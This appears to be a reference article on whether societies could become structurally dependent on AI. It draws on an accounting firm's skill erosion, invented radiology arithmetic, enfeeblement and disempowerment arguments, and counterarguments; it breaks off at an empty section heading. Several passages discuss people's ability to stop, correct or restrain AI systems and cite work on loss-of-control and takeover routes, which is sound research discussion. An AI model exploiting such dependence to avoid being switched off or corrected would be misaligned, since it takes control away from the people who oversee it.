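# Civilisational cognitive dependency: could a society lose the ability to run essential functions without AI?

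## What it would mean for a society to depend on AI

Civilisational cognitive dependency is a proposed name for a condition in which a society can no longer do some of its essential work without artificial intelligence. This work is mostly mental, such as reading medical scans, maintaining software and planning for emergencies. People have handed parts of it to machines for decades, often with little loss. But a society might struggle to resume the work if AI became unavailable after the people who once did it had forgotten how or moved on, and others had never learned. Some writers regard this dependency as a danger to civilisation. Others think it is a normal part of using tools, or that the problem is how few companies supply the best AI.

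Something similar has happened on a small scale at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, reconstructed the events from 25 interviews. The firm kept other companies' books, which included fixed-asset accounting, or tracking how a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. The task is hard in that country because the accounts and the tax return follow different rules, and accountants must carry the difference forward correctly each year. In 2008 the firm brought in a program that did nearly all of this work. An accountant typed in the purchase prices and depreciation methods, and the program produced a report that looked just like the tax form. The tax office almost stopped sending queries, and in time the accountants almost stopped checking the reports.

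In 2015 the managers removed the program because they wanted one system for the whole company. Its replacement had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants went back to spreadsheets and found that they could no longer do the work. The one colleague whose job included maintaining the team's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had made the yearly adjustments that the old program used to make automatically, and one accountant told the researchers that the team "kind of didn't even know" about them. Consultants from the program's vendor had to trace the errors and produce correct reports. Meanwhile, the accountants studied the old manual, worked backwards from old files and took compulsory courses. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly recovering.

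The case involved ordinary accounting software, which is very different from the AI of 2026, and a single firm where only a handful of people did the work. But firms seldom let outsiders observe such an episode, and this one has most of the features that worry people about a whole society depending on AI.

In July 2026, the writer Sergey Kaminov named the larger worry "civilisational cognitive dependency". *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure* (Kaminov, 2026) defines it as the condition of a society that is "structurally unable to maintain critical intellectual, technical or administrative functions" without continuous access to AI. These functions include software maintenance, medical diagnosis, logistics, legal interpretation and government decision-making, but not everyday individual skills such as writing an email. Kaminov acknowledges in the notes that the essay is a conceptual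 proposal. It contains no original data, so it cannot show whether any society is in or near this condition, but it offers a definition that one can try to make precise.

An *essential function* here is a service whose interruption for more than a short time causes serious harm, such as emergency diagnosis or keeping the power grid running. Fixed-asset accounting is not one. *Delegation* means handing a task, or a share of tasks, to an AI system. It may lead only to *reliance*, where people use the tool because it helps but could still do the essential part of the work another way. Or it may lead to *structural dependence*, where they cannot keep an essential function at its minimum level without AI, or cannot restore it in time if they lose AI. Kaminov's definition concerns structural dependence, whereas most complaints about people leaning on chatbots concern reliance.

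### A person, an organisation, a society

Ability can go missing at three levels, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the next.

A person can end up without a skill in two ways. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because AI does the work they would have learned it from. Medical writers now use both terms. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, applies never-skilling to students whose reasoning AI has largely done for them and deskilling to experienced clinicians, and adds "mis-skilling" for people who learn faulty reasoning from AI's mistakes. The accounting firm had a case of each of the first two. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same events,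 describes them. Nobody could have told the two accountants apart by their reports while the program ran, but one had forgotten how to do the work by hand and the other had never done it without the program.

Kaminov takes a test for this level from another conceptual paper, by Pascal Montagnon. A person passes if, after finishing a task with AI, they can reconstruct the reasoning, identify its assumptions, propose alternatives and apply the logic to a new problem. A student who built an argument and then used AI to criticise it would pass, while one who asked AI for the argument and polished the wording would not, even if their essays were equally good.

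An organisation can be safe even if many of its people could not do their work without AI, provided enough others could. Its trouble starts when it loses its skilled staff and the records from which new staff could learn. The accounting firm had let its knowledge collect in one employee, so a single resignation did great damage, but it still had a manual and old client files to study. Kaminov imagines a company that has stopped writing technical documentation that people can read, because its AI coding agent can interpret the software directly. If that company lost the agent, it would also lose its explanation of the software.

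Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that an organisation does not get its old abilities back simply by switching an AI system off, and calls the missing judgement and expertise "capability debris". The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Frimpong's confident phrasing suggests. Neither of the two cases described at length, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, documents a loss of skill. The evidence for that loss comes from older research on automation and from the same accounting firm.

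The firm recovered because other people still knew the work. The vendor had consultants, the chamber of commerce had teachers, and colleagues in other departments could help with the tax law. A society is dependent when no organisation can step in like this, which can happen even while some experts remain. If every accounting firm in the country had lost the same program in the same week, the vendor's consultants would have been just as competent, but all those firms would have needed them at the same time. A society's dependence is therefore a matter of how much spare ability it has compared with how many organisations need it at once, which a study of one firm cannot measure. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model, concludes that a society which has fully delegated a capability cannot regain it by policy alone, but the paper concedes that current evidence supports its rates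 of skill decay and not its predictions of thresholds.

### Withdrawal, and the test of a week, a month or a year

*Withdrawal* here means the loss of access to AI for any reason. The causes Kaminov lists include war, sanctions, cyberattack, shortages of energy or chips, and a provider that cuts off its customers or attaches conditions to their access. These causes differ in reach, since a supplier's decision removes only its own models, while sanctions might remove every foreign model.

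Kaminov fears an "AI Withdrawal Shock", a rapid fall in the performance of institutions when they lose the AI that essential systems have come to depend on, or when that AI is restricted or gets worse. In Kaminov's account, seven factors determine how severe the shock would be. The first is how deeply AI reaches into critical functions, which determines how much work falls back on people. How much of that work they can do depends on the next three: the expertise that remains, whether the infrastructure can run in a reduced manual mode, and whether the documentation makes sense without AI. The fifth and sixth are whether another model can replace the missing one and whether access is widespread or controlled by a few. The last is how quickly people can rebuild lost competence, which affects how long the disruption lasts. The checklist is sensible, but Kaminov doesn't weight the factors or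 offer a way to measure them, so two investigators could apply it to the same hospital and reach opposite conclusions.

The test that goes with it is more useful. It concerns *reversibility*, which is whether, and how fast, an organisation or society can return to doing a function without AI. In Kaminov's version, an organisation, sector or state passes if it could continue its essential functions after its most capable AI systems disappeared for one week, one month or one year. Service may be slower and less efficient, but it must be safe and someone involved must be able to explain it.

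The three durations test different things. For a week, an organisation can postpone work that isn't urgent and ask its staff to work late, but these measures aren't enough for a month. A year is long enough to hire and retrain staff, if there are people available to hire and people who can train them. The accounting firm got through with the vendor's help, but on its own it would have failed at all three durations, because its skills were still recovering about two years after the program was gone.

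Having permission to go back is different from being able to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause catastrophe, points out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still find it very hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The accounting firm's managers had all the authority they needed, and they used it without knowing what they were switching off.

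Kaminov's definition covers AI in general, but the test removes only the *most capable* systems. A hospital that lost the best model and carried on with last year's, running on its own machines, would pass the test even though it could not work at all without AI. Kaminov's supporting questions mix the two as well. One is whether doctors could continue diagnosing, and another is whether a country could replace a foreign AI provider. Both are good questions, but they can have different answers.

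### A working criterion

The test also leaves open how much service is enough and how long is too long. British financial regulators have already had to deal with this for banks and similar firms. They require each firm to identify its important services, to set an "impact tolerance" for each (the greatest disruption, in length or extent, that is tolerable), and to show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, extends the method to services that use AI. Joining Shelby's tolerances to Kaminov's test gives a working criterion, which is this reference's own construction and should not be blamed on either author:

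*An essential function depends on AI if, with AI gone and other tools still working, the service stays below its minimum level for longer than people can tolerate.*

A function's *fallback capacity* (F) is the amount of essential work that people and simpler tools could do if AI were unavailable. The function is dependent on AI when F would stay below the minimum level (M) for longer than the maximum tolerable time (T). F can change after AI is withdrawn, as staff relearn the work or retired colleagues return. M can also change, because work that could be postponed at first may become urgent.

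The condition "other tools still working" excludes disasters that would disable much else along with AI. A long power cut would stop the hospital's scanners as well as its software, so the effects would show dependence on electricity rather than on AI specifically.

The minimum level has to include correctness. Shelby observes that AI systems often fail by gradually getting worse while still answering on time, so a monitor that checks only whether the service is running misses the problem. People who take over from a machine can fail the same way. After 2015 the accounting firm kept producing balance sheets, but some were wrong, and it was outsiders who noticed.

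An organisation that loses its AI can avoid harm by having its staff do the work, switching to another AI supplier, or letting the work wait. Staff count under the criterion because they provide the fallback capacity, and the ability to wait counts because it means a larger T. A substitute AI supplier is worth having, since it may well prevent the harm on the day, but it does not count because it shows only that the organisation does not depend on one particular company.

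This criterion differs from Shelby's classification, which sorts a firm's uses of AI into three classes. A use is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method within its tolerance, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. A bank that could change models in an afternoon, but had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand, would belong in the substitutable class. That is the right answer for a bank worried about its supplier, but by the criterion above, the function still depends on AI. Conversely, a hospital may be tied to a single AI company by its contracts and software, yet have enough doctors to manage without any AI. Its minimum service depends on neither the company nor AI, though the hospital may struggle for a while if the company fails.

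A second AI supplier gives less protection if both suppliers can fail at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported, using an outage-tracking company's figures, that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which belong to three competing companies, were all down at once on the morning of 3 September 2026. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed them. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers identified no common cause. The failures may have been a coincidence, or they may have been a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several supposedly independent systems because of something they share. Either way, a customer who had paid for two of the three services as a precaution would have been unable to use either.

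Losing all AI for a year seems unlikely, because many capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Kaminov recommends keeping such models as a reserve, and their availability may turn out to be the most important practical consideration. The criterion does not measure how likely the loss is, so a function may meet it and never come to harm. Even so, knowing which functions would depend entirely on the reserve is useful.

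Fallback capacity is also easy to overstate. Shelby argues that human oversight, which firms commonly name as their protection against AI failure, protects them only if the people are there, can still do the job without AI, and practise often enough to stay able to do it. Where the old process has closed or deteriorated, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". In one of Shelby's examples, all of which are invented, a financial firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions. The firm is safe as long as its call centre could take all the calls. When it shrinks the call centre to save money, it moves towards a dependence that it cannot undo in time, even though the assistant has not changed.

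### Ten radiologists, then four

The same thing can happen in a hospital, and a little arithmetic shows how. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose ten radiologists working with AI read 1,000 scans a day, 400 of them urgent. Without AI, each can read 50, for a total of 500. The department relies on AI in the sense that losing it tonight would make tomorrow unpleasant, but the radiologists could still read all the urgent scans and 100 of the others.

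Some years later the AI is better and the department is smaller. Four radiologists now produce the same 1,000 readings a day with AI. They seldom read scans without it, and when they do, each can manage 40 a day, or 160 between them. The number of urgent scans has not changed.

| | Ten radiologists | Four radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read per day with AI | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scans per radiologist per day without AI | 50 | 40 |
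| Total per day without AI | 500 | 160 |
| Urgent scans per day | 400 | 400 |
| Urgent scans unread each day without AI | 0 | 240 |

If AI disappeared now, 240 urgent scans would go unread each day. At 40 scans each, the hospital would need ten radiologists to reach its minimum, six more than it has. Training a radiologist takes years, and an urgent scan can wait perhaps hours. The hospital therefore depends on AI, but a manager who looks only at daily output would not see this, because output is still 1,000 scans. A good record of diagnoses made with AI would not show whether the hospital could manage without it either. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) cites emerging evidence that success with assistance may conceal poorer performance once the assistance stops.

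The staffing cuts contributed more than the loss of skill to the fall from 500 to 160 scans a day. If the hospital had kept all ten radiologists but their skills had slipped to 40 scans a day each, it could still have read 400, exactly the minimum. If it had cut the department to four but their skills had stayed intact, it could have read 200, half of what it needed. With these numbers, the staffing cuts alone would make the hospital dependent on AI, while the loss of skill alone would leave it just able to cope. Other numbers would give a different result, but a study that measures only how well individual doctors read scans without AI could miss most of the problem, or find a real decline in a hospital that is in no danger.

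Even in the comfortable case, a hospital that passes Kaminov's test for a week may fail it for a year without losing any staff, because its backlog grows. With ten radiologists and no AI, 500 non-urgent scans go unread every day, which adds up to 3,500 after a week and 15,000 after 30 days. Some of those patients will get worse while they wait, and their scans will become urgent. The department can absorb up to 100 such cases a day with its spare readings, but any more will push it below its minimum.

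The smaller department might still cope if it could borrow six radiologists from a neighbour. But suppose the region has five such hospitals, each with the same number of patients, and all five have made the same cuts. Together, their 20 radiologists can read 800 scans a day without AI, but they have 2,000 urgent scans to read.

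## The view that dependence on AI endangers a civilisation

The five hospitals in that example could have got into trouble without anyone making a foolish decision. Each found that AI read scans well, each had a budget to keep to, and each stopped replacing radiologists who no longer seemed necessary. Writers who regard dependence on AI as a danger to civilisation expect much the same to happen across essential work. They differ in emphasis, but put together, their argument has four steps:

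1. AI comes to do a task better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Competition punishes any organisation that goes on paying people who could do the task without AI.
3. Those people leave, retire or forget, and nobody trains successors.
4. When the society wants to go back, it cannot do so in time to prevent serious harm.

On this view, competition is the main reason organisations come to depend on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) compares a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing company that uses manual looms while its rivals use industrial ones. A firm that adopts AI but keeps staff who could manage without it is at less of a disadvantage, since it works as fast as its rivals and only has higher costs. In a business with thin margins, those costs may still be enough to ruin it. A public hospital may have no rivals, but it too faces financial pressure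 to cut such staff.

Human capacity can shrink even before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect a machine to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning it, and firms have less reason to train them. A medical student who thinks AI will soon read most scans may choose a specialty other than radiology, even if that prediction turns out to be wrong.

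In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, dependent on a vast machine, and die when it breaks down because nobody remembers how to repair it. In Isaac Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), people have left calculation to computers for so long that a technician who can multiply on paper astonishes government officials.

### Enfeeblement

Researchers on AI risk call the human side of this process *enfeeblement*. Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, also uses the term and defines it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of AI's assistance or interference. The main danger it describes is that weakened people and institutions would mismanage the hazardous technologies they had inherited. It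 recommends tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to detect any decline. Such measurements might catch a general weakening, but they would miss a case like that of the four radiologists, whose literacy and numeracy are presumably intact.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe "a gradual slide into dependence" that reinforces itself. In their account, society's problems become faster-moving and more complicated, partly because of AI, and only more AI can cope with them. As people hand over more of the work, they have less reason to learn how it is done, and eventually they no longer understand how their civilisation works.

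In a later survey, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) suggest that people who leave decisions to AI may lose both the practical skill and the ability to recognise when the AI's advice is inappropriate. The second loss matters because someone who has lost only the skill still knows when to ask for help. They also extend the idea to organisations. When a bank or an employer automates its decisions, the public loses the employees who might have used their own judgement on someone's behalf. They argue that, past some threshold, a society will have dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that going back becomes practically impossible.

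They do not say where the threshold is. Their example of a skill already in decline is finding one's way without satellite navigation, which is very different from running a power grid. Both works compare the end state to the film *WALL-E*, in which machines attend to people's every need. Enfeeblement is best read as a hypothesis about where many small losses might lead. A society can also become dependent without enfeeblement, just as the invented hospital became dependent mainly by cutting staff.

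### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry less that people will lose abilities than that those abilities will no longer be needed. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The researchers think this need is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

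In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms pay people because their work is useful, and produce what people want because people have money. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and so would consumers' influence. States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

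The comparison with oil states is suggestive but loose. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside income alone does not end democracy. But oil replaces only taxpayers, while AI might also replace officials and soldiers. A state could respond by taxing AI profits to support everyone who had lost their wages, but it would then control its citizens' income while no longer relying on their taxes.

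This loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *gradual disempowerment*, differs from structural dependence. A population could keep all its skills and still lose its influence because nobody wanted to hire it. But fallback capacity connects the two. Hospital staff who could run the wards without AI have some bargaining power even when the AI is working, since their employer may need them one day. If they forget how, their employer has much less reason to worry about a strike. Kulveit and colleagues do not make this argument about fallback capacity, but it follows fairly directly from theirs.

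Their scenario also needs AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Kaminov's withdrawal shock, by contrast, happens when AI becomes unavailable. Good evidence that AI will always be available should therefore reassure someone who fears the shock, but not someone who fears disempowerment.

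### The paradox of well-behaved AI

Much work on AI safety aims to produce "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what people intend. Kaminov argues that success would create a problem, because the safer, more useful and more dependable AI becomes, the more easily a society comes to depend on always having it. Kaminov calls this the "aligned AI paradox".

If an AI system often makes mistakes, a hospital has to employ doctors who can catch them, and catching them keeps the doctors in practice. If the system is almost never wrong, checking it looks wasteful, so the hospital stops paying for it and the people who did it find other work. The accountants described earlier almost stopped checking for much the same reason. None of this requires the AI to be hostile or even faulty. Kaminov dates the catastrophe from the years in which people dismantle the alternatives, well before any AI fails.

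More dependable AI lowers the probability of losing it but may raise the damage if that happens, so a society could end up more or less safe overall. The expected damage is the probability multiplied by the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a 10% chance each year of losing its AI and would then suffer 5 units of damage, which gives an expected damage of 0.5 units a year. A more dependable system cuts the chance to 1%, but the service lets its staff go and would now suffer 100 units. The expected damage doubles to 1. If the damage had risen only to 30 units, the expected damage would have fallen to 0.3. The paradox describes a tendency, which may or may not outweigh the gain in dependability.

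But "dependable" can mean either accurate or likely to remain available. An AI system's record of correct diagnoses is evidence of how well it reads scans, but a hospital can't use it to estimate the chance that war, sanctions or a supplier's bankruptcy will cut off access. If the hospital cuts its staff because the diagnoses are good, losing the system would do more damage and would be just as likely as before. Kaminov's argument is most convincing in this case. Even then, the hospital would have to weigh that risk against the possibly large number of patients whom the better system had diagnosed correctly in the meantime.

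### If nobody ever takes the AI away

The strongest objection to this view is that dependence harms nobody as long as the AI keeps running. City dwellers depend on piped water, and few could find safe water for a month without it, yet they are healthier for having it. If AI will stay available, a hospital that pays for spare radiologists is spending money it could have spent on patients. Open-weight models strengthen the objection. Replying that AI might still become unavailable is not enough, because the cost of preparing for that is certain and Kaminov doesn't estimate how likely it is.

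Dependence can do harm even while the AI is working, because it weakens people's power to stop the system, correct it or bargain over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of routes to catastrophe, lists six factors that affect whether people can interrupt a dangerous process involving AI. They need to locate the process, see what it is doing, have the authority to act and be able to isolate the parts involved. It also matters how far important functions depend on the system, and whether there is a fallback that would not fail along with it. An off switch helps with isolation but does not provide a fallback. The paper does not weight the six factors, so it shows how dependence could weaken control but not by how much.

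Dependence on AI can do harm even when the AI remains available. Suppose a hospital discovers that its radiology AI misreads 2% of urgent scans and that the repair will take a week. At 400 urgent scans a day, that means eight wrong readings daily. A department with ten radiologists could switch the AI off and read the urgent scans itself, while most other scans waited. A department with four would leave 240 urgent scans unread each day if it did the same. It would be right to leave the faulty AI on, and 56 patients would get a wrong reading over the week. A second supplier's AI would solve the problem, provided that it did not have the same fault.

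People may become reluctant to turn AI off before anything goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that once AI is embedded in power grids or the internet, many people will not want an easy way to deactivate it, because they would see the switch itself as a threat to reliable service.

People may also refuse to switch off an AI system for reasons that have little to do with lost capacity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI an engineering method for tracing accidents to failures of control. It describes controllers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to. Some fear disrupting a critical service, which is dependence in the sense used here. Others want to protect revenue, face pressure from powerful investors, or have staked their reputations on the project. A company with enough capable staff could have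 all of those other motives, so its refusal would not show that it was dependent.

So far, the usual obstacle to stopping harmful AI seems to have been a lack of legal authority rather than dependence. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people stop harmful AI, examined 632 cases in which a stop was possible but did not happen. In 506 of them, or four-fifths, nobody had the legal authority to carry it out. Where the harm was physical, or the system acted with some autonomy, the missing element was more often technical. These figures count against any claim that dependence already explains most failures to stop AI. Dependence could still play a smaller role, since lawmakers may hesitate to create a power to switch off something their voters rely on.

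Dependence weakens a customer's bargaining position. A customer who cannot do without a service has to accept the supplier's price and conditions. The supplier may never need to cut anyone off, because the possibility of losing the service is enough to make customers comply. How much this matters depends on how many suppliers there are.

### What dependence adds to the cost of restraint

The same reasoning applies to governments that might want to block or slow the most advanced AI. Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* what could take that option away from them. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and uses as a model a proposed international agreement under which states would ban the training of AI models with more than a set amount of computing. They would also gather AI chips into monitored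 data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and verify one another's compliance.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make such a regime burdensome or unworkable and grades each by how easily it could be reversed. Dependence, which shares an entry with public support for AI, is graded "difficult", the middle of three grades. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible drawbacks of restraint grow. Barnett believes the dangers of continuing would probably outweigh those drawbacks, but voters would feel the drawbacks first. Dependence would also give AI companies more political influence.

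The regime, however, limits the training of new models, and people could keep using existing ones unless those were themselves catastrophically dangerous. A hospital would keep its scan-reading system and give up only the better one it might have had later. Dependence on today's AI therefore adds less to the harm from a limit on training than one might expect. Much of the remaining opposition would come from investors who had bet on further progress and from people hoping for new treatments.

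AI becomes harder to control once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as large data centres. If rival states did not trust each other's monitoring, they might, as a last resort, switch off all their chips. The four radiologists would then have to read 160 scans a day again. Restraint is much less disruptive before such a model exists, but that is also when it is hardest to persuade anyone that restraint is necessary. Grey and Segerie call the general problem the Collingridge dilemma: people can steer a technology most easily before they know its effects, and by the time they know them, it is too embedded to change without great difficulty.

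### What would sink the view

Each step of the argument is an empirical claim, and the view fails if any of them is false. The argument requires AI to take over whole functions. If essential work still needs people at every stage, doing it will keep them in practice, but AI has improved too quickly for that to be a safe assumption.

This view assumes that competition puts those who keep spare capacity at a disadvantage, which is the assumption governments could most easily make false. Grey and Segerie note that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut back on safety testing, because regulators would reject the drug and injured patients would sue. If every hospital had to keep enough radiologists who could work without AI, doing so would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. However, such a rule would not bind other countries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry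 between states to be one of the main pressures to hand work to AI.

The society must also lose the capacity to run essential functions without AI and fail to regain it in time. If skills survive years of disuse, or if people can relearn them before much harm is done, a society may depend on AI for a while without being in great danger. The accounting firm took about two years to recover, with outside help. That would be far too slow for emergency medicine, but a single firm is weak evidence.

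The reply about stopping and correcting AI also depends on the claim that the loss of a service deters people from switching off a system they know to be harmful. If governments and companies regularly accept the disruption, or have a safe substitute ready, most of the reply fails and the view again depends on how likely AI is to be withdrawn.

An argument with four steps can be weaker than it feels. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The true figure could be higher, because the steps are probably not independent, and very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once. One essential function going through all four steps would be enough to cause serious harm, but a whole civilisation would be in danger only if many functions did so and failed close enough together that the people who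 could still manage one of them could not rescue the rest.

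## The view that AI is one more tool people rely on

Almost nobody could build a telephone or make a pane of glass, and most people never need to. Those who see AI as one more tool expect dependence on it to be just as ordinary. They can accept that people will lose some skills, but they deny that the losses endanger a society. Their reason is that people have handed mental work to tools for thousands of years and have mostly gained by it. They make four separate arguments, about writing, the mind, the division of labour and pocket calculators.

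### A warning about writing

The fear that a new tool will weaken the mind is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his invention of writing to King Thamus. Theuth promises that it will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that Theuth is too fond of the invention to judge it. He predicts that people who can write things down will stop exercising their memories, and that people who read widely without a teacher will seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Socrates adds that a text cannot explain itself, because anyone who questions it gets the same words back.

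Writing let people know far more than anyone could remember, and Thamus's warning that it would weaken memory survives only because Plato wrote it down. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a 2025 article, compares this warning with present worries about AI and critical thinking. The argument is that if people raised the same alarm over writing and were wrong, they are probably wrong about AI too.

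But Thamus was probably right about memory, since people who can look things up have less reason to learn them by heart. His mistake was to think that the loss mattered more than the gain. The story shows that giving up a mental skill can be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the skill survives. Modern societies depend completely on writing, and no large hospital could keep its patients safe without written records. This dependence does little harm because writing is hard to take away. No supplier can switch it off, and any literate person can teach it.

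A record of failed warnings is weak evidence, because people repeat the warnings that now look silly and forget the ones that came true. Anyone who had told the accounting firm in 2008 that its new program would make the accountants forget their work would have been right, but such warnings seldom become famous. Even if ten earlier alarms had all proved false, a rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance that the next one is true at (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%. That is a high chance if the harm is to a whole civilisation. The rule also assumes that the eleventh case is like the other ten, which is what people disagree about.

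### Otto's notebook

Even the word "loss" may be a mistake if a person's mind can include the tools they use. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto knew where the museum was even before he opened the notebook. They rely on a *parity principle*, under which a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside the head.

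By this reasoning, a doctor who reads scans well with a dependable AI system has not lost the ability to read scans, because the ability belongs to the doctor and the system together. Judging the doctor's ability without the system would be like judging Otto's knowledge of museums without his notebook.

Clark and Chalmers count only some tools as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can access it easily, trusts its contents without further thought, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. *Extended Implicit Bias* explains that they needed such conditions to answer the "cognitive bloat" objection that a whole library might otherwise count as part of its readers' minds. They therefore cannot drop the requirement that the tool be available, and they concede that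 there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when Otto needed it.

This argument applies only if AI is available, and people worried about withdrawal fear that it may not be. Clark and Chalmers answer the objection about occasional interruptions by pointing out that brains also stop working properly when people are asleep or drunk, and nobody concludes that their memories were never really theirs. That is a fair answer for one person, but it doesn't cover everyone losing the same ability at once. A hospital can find cover for one drunk doctor, but not if every doctor in the country is drunk on the same morning. AI services can fail many people at once, as customers of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok found in September 2026.

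The condition about trust raises a different difficulty. The accountants who had nearly stopped checking their program's reports met it almost perfectly. But a careful hospital wants its doctors to question what the AI tells them, and the more they do, the less the AI resembles Otto's notebook. A doctor also hasn't already accepted a new diagnosis, as Otto had accepted each entry. Using AI is more like asking a colleague. Clark and Chalmers allow that another person can hold part of one's beliefs, and they give an accountant as one example.

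Even if they are right about all of this, the same number of scans go unread when the AI stops, whatever we call the doctor's ability. Clark and Chalmers say that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. They also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Someone who accepts their theory therefore has more reason to protect the supply of AI, and the best way may be to make it more like a notebook. An open-weight model on a hospital's own computers, with its own source of power, would come fairly close.

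### What nobody knows about pencils

Leonard Read, the founder of an American organisation that promotes free markets, wrote the essay *I, Pencil* (1958) in the voice of a pencil. Read claims that no single person knows how to make one. The cedar comes from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and the clay mixed with it from Mississippi. Loggers need saws, sawmakers need steel, and somebody has to feed the loggers. Millions of people contribute, and even the president of the pencil company knows only a tiny part of the process. American factories still made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

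Read wanted to show that people can cooperate through markets without a government directing them. Defenders of AI need only his observation that no one understands the whole process of making a pencil. If people can have plenty of pencils anyway, they can presumably have good diagnoses without anyone understanding the whole process behind them. An objector who demands that people be able to do all their own essential work is asking for something no society has had since the division of labour began.

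Yet somebody understands each part of Read's pencil. The logger knows nothing about graphite, but the miner does. Read was considering how many of the necessary skills one person has, but dependence on AI is about how many people have each skill. A society can do very well when each person has only one of a thousand necessary skills, as long as enough people have each one. When people delegate a task to AI, the number who can do it may fall to zero.

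The skills Read describes also persist because people are paid to use them. The miner mines graphite for a wage, and the competition described earlier would end that wage if AI did the work more cheaply.

A defender can reply that the skill still exists in the AI, and may be safer there than in a human head. Miners retire and die, while a company can copy a model exactly and store it in several countries. This makes a skill less likely to disappear completely than it sounds. But a stored model is useful only to people who have the machines to run it and can tell whether its answers are right. Exact copies also share the same faults, whereas a thousand miners will make different mistakes and some will notice the others' errors.

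### Electricity and the people who restore it

Electricity may be the best comparison for this view. A modern city that loses power soon loses its lifts, refrigerators and traffic lights, and often its water pumps. This is structural dependence by any reasonable definition, yet hardly anyone wants to give up electricity, so a society need not avoid every such dependence.

People also prepare for losing electricity. Hospitals keep backup generators. Many power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so grid operators arrange for some that can start on their own after a total failure, which engineers call a "black start". Anyone who says that AI is like electricity should therefore want similar preparations for losing AI.

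The people who maintain the grid understand it, and they can still drive to a substation when the power is off. AI may come to diagnose and repair the data centres, networks and software it runs on, so a failure could disable the AI needed to fix it. A similar failure that did not involve AI happened in October 2021, when Facebook and the company's other services went offline for about six hours. The fault also broke tools that engineers would normally have used to fix it. Some of them had to go to the data centres in person, where they knew what to do. If AI had been doing that work for ten years, perhaps nobody would have known. Operators could avoid this by keeping a separate set of repair tools and people who practise with them, so the danger is a reason to use AI carefully but does not prove that AI must be different from electricity.

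### What calculators did to arithmetic

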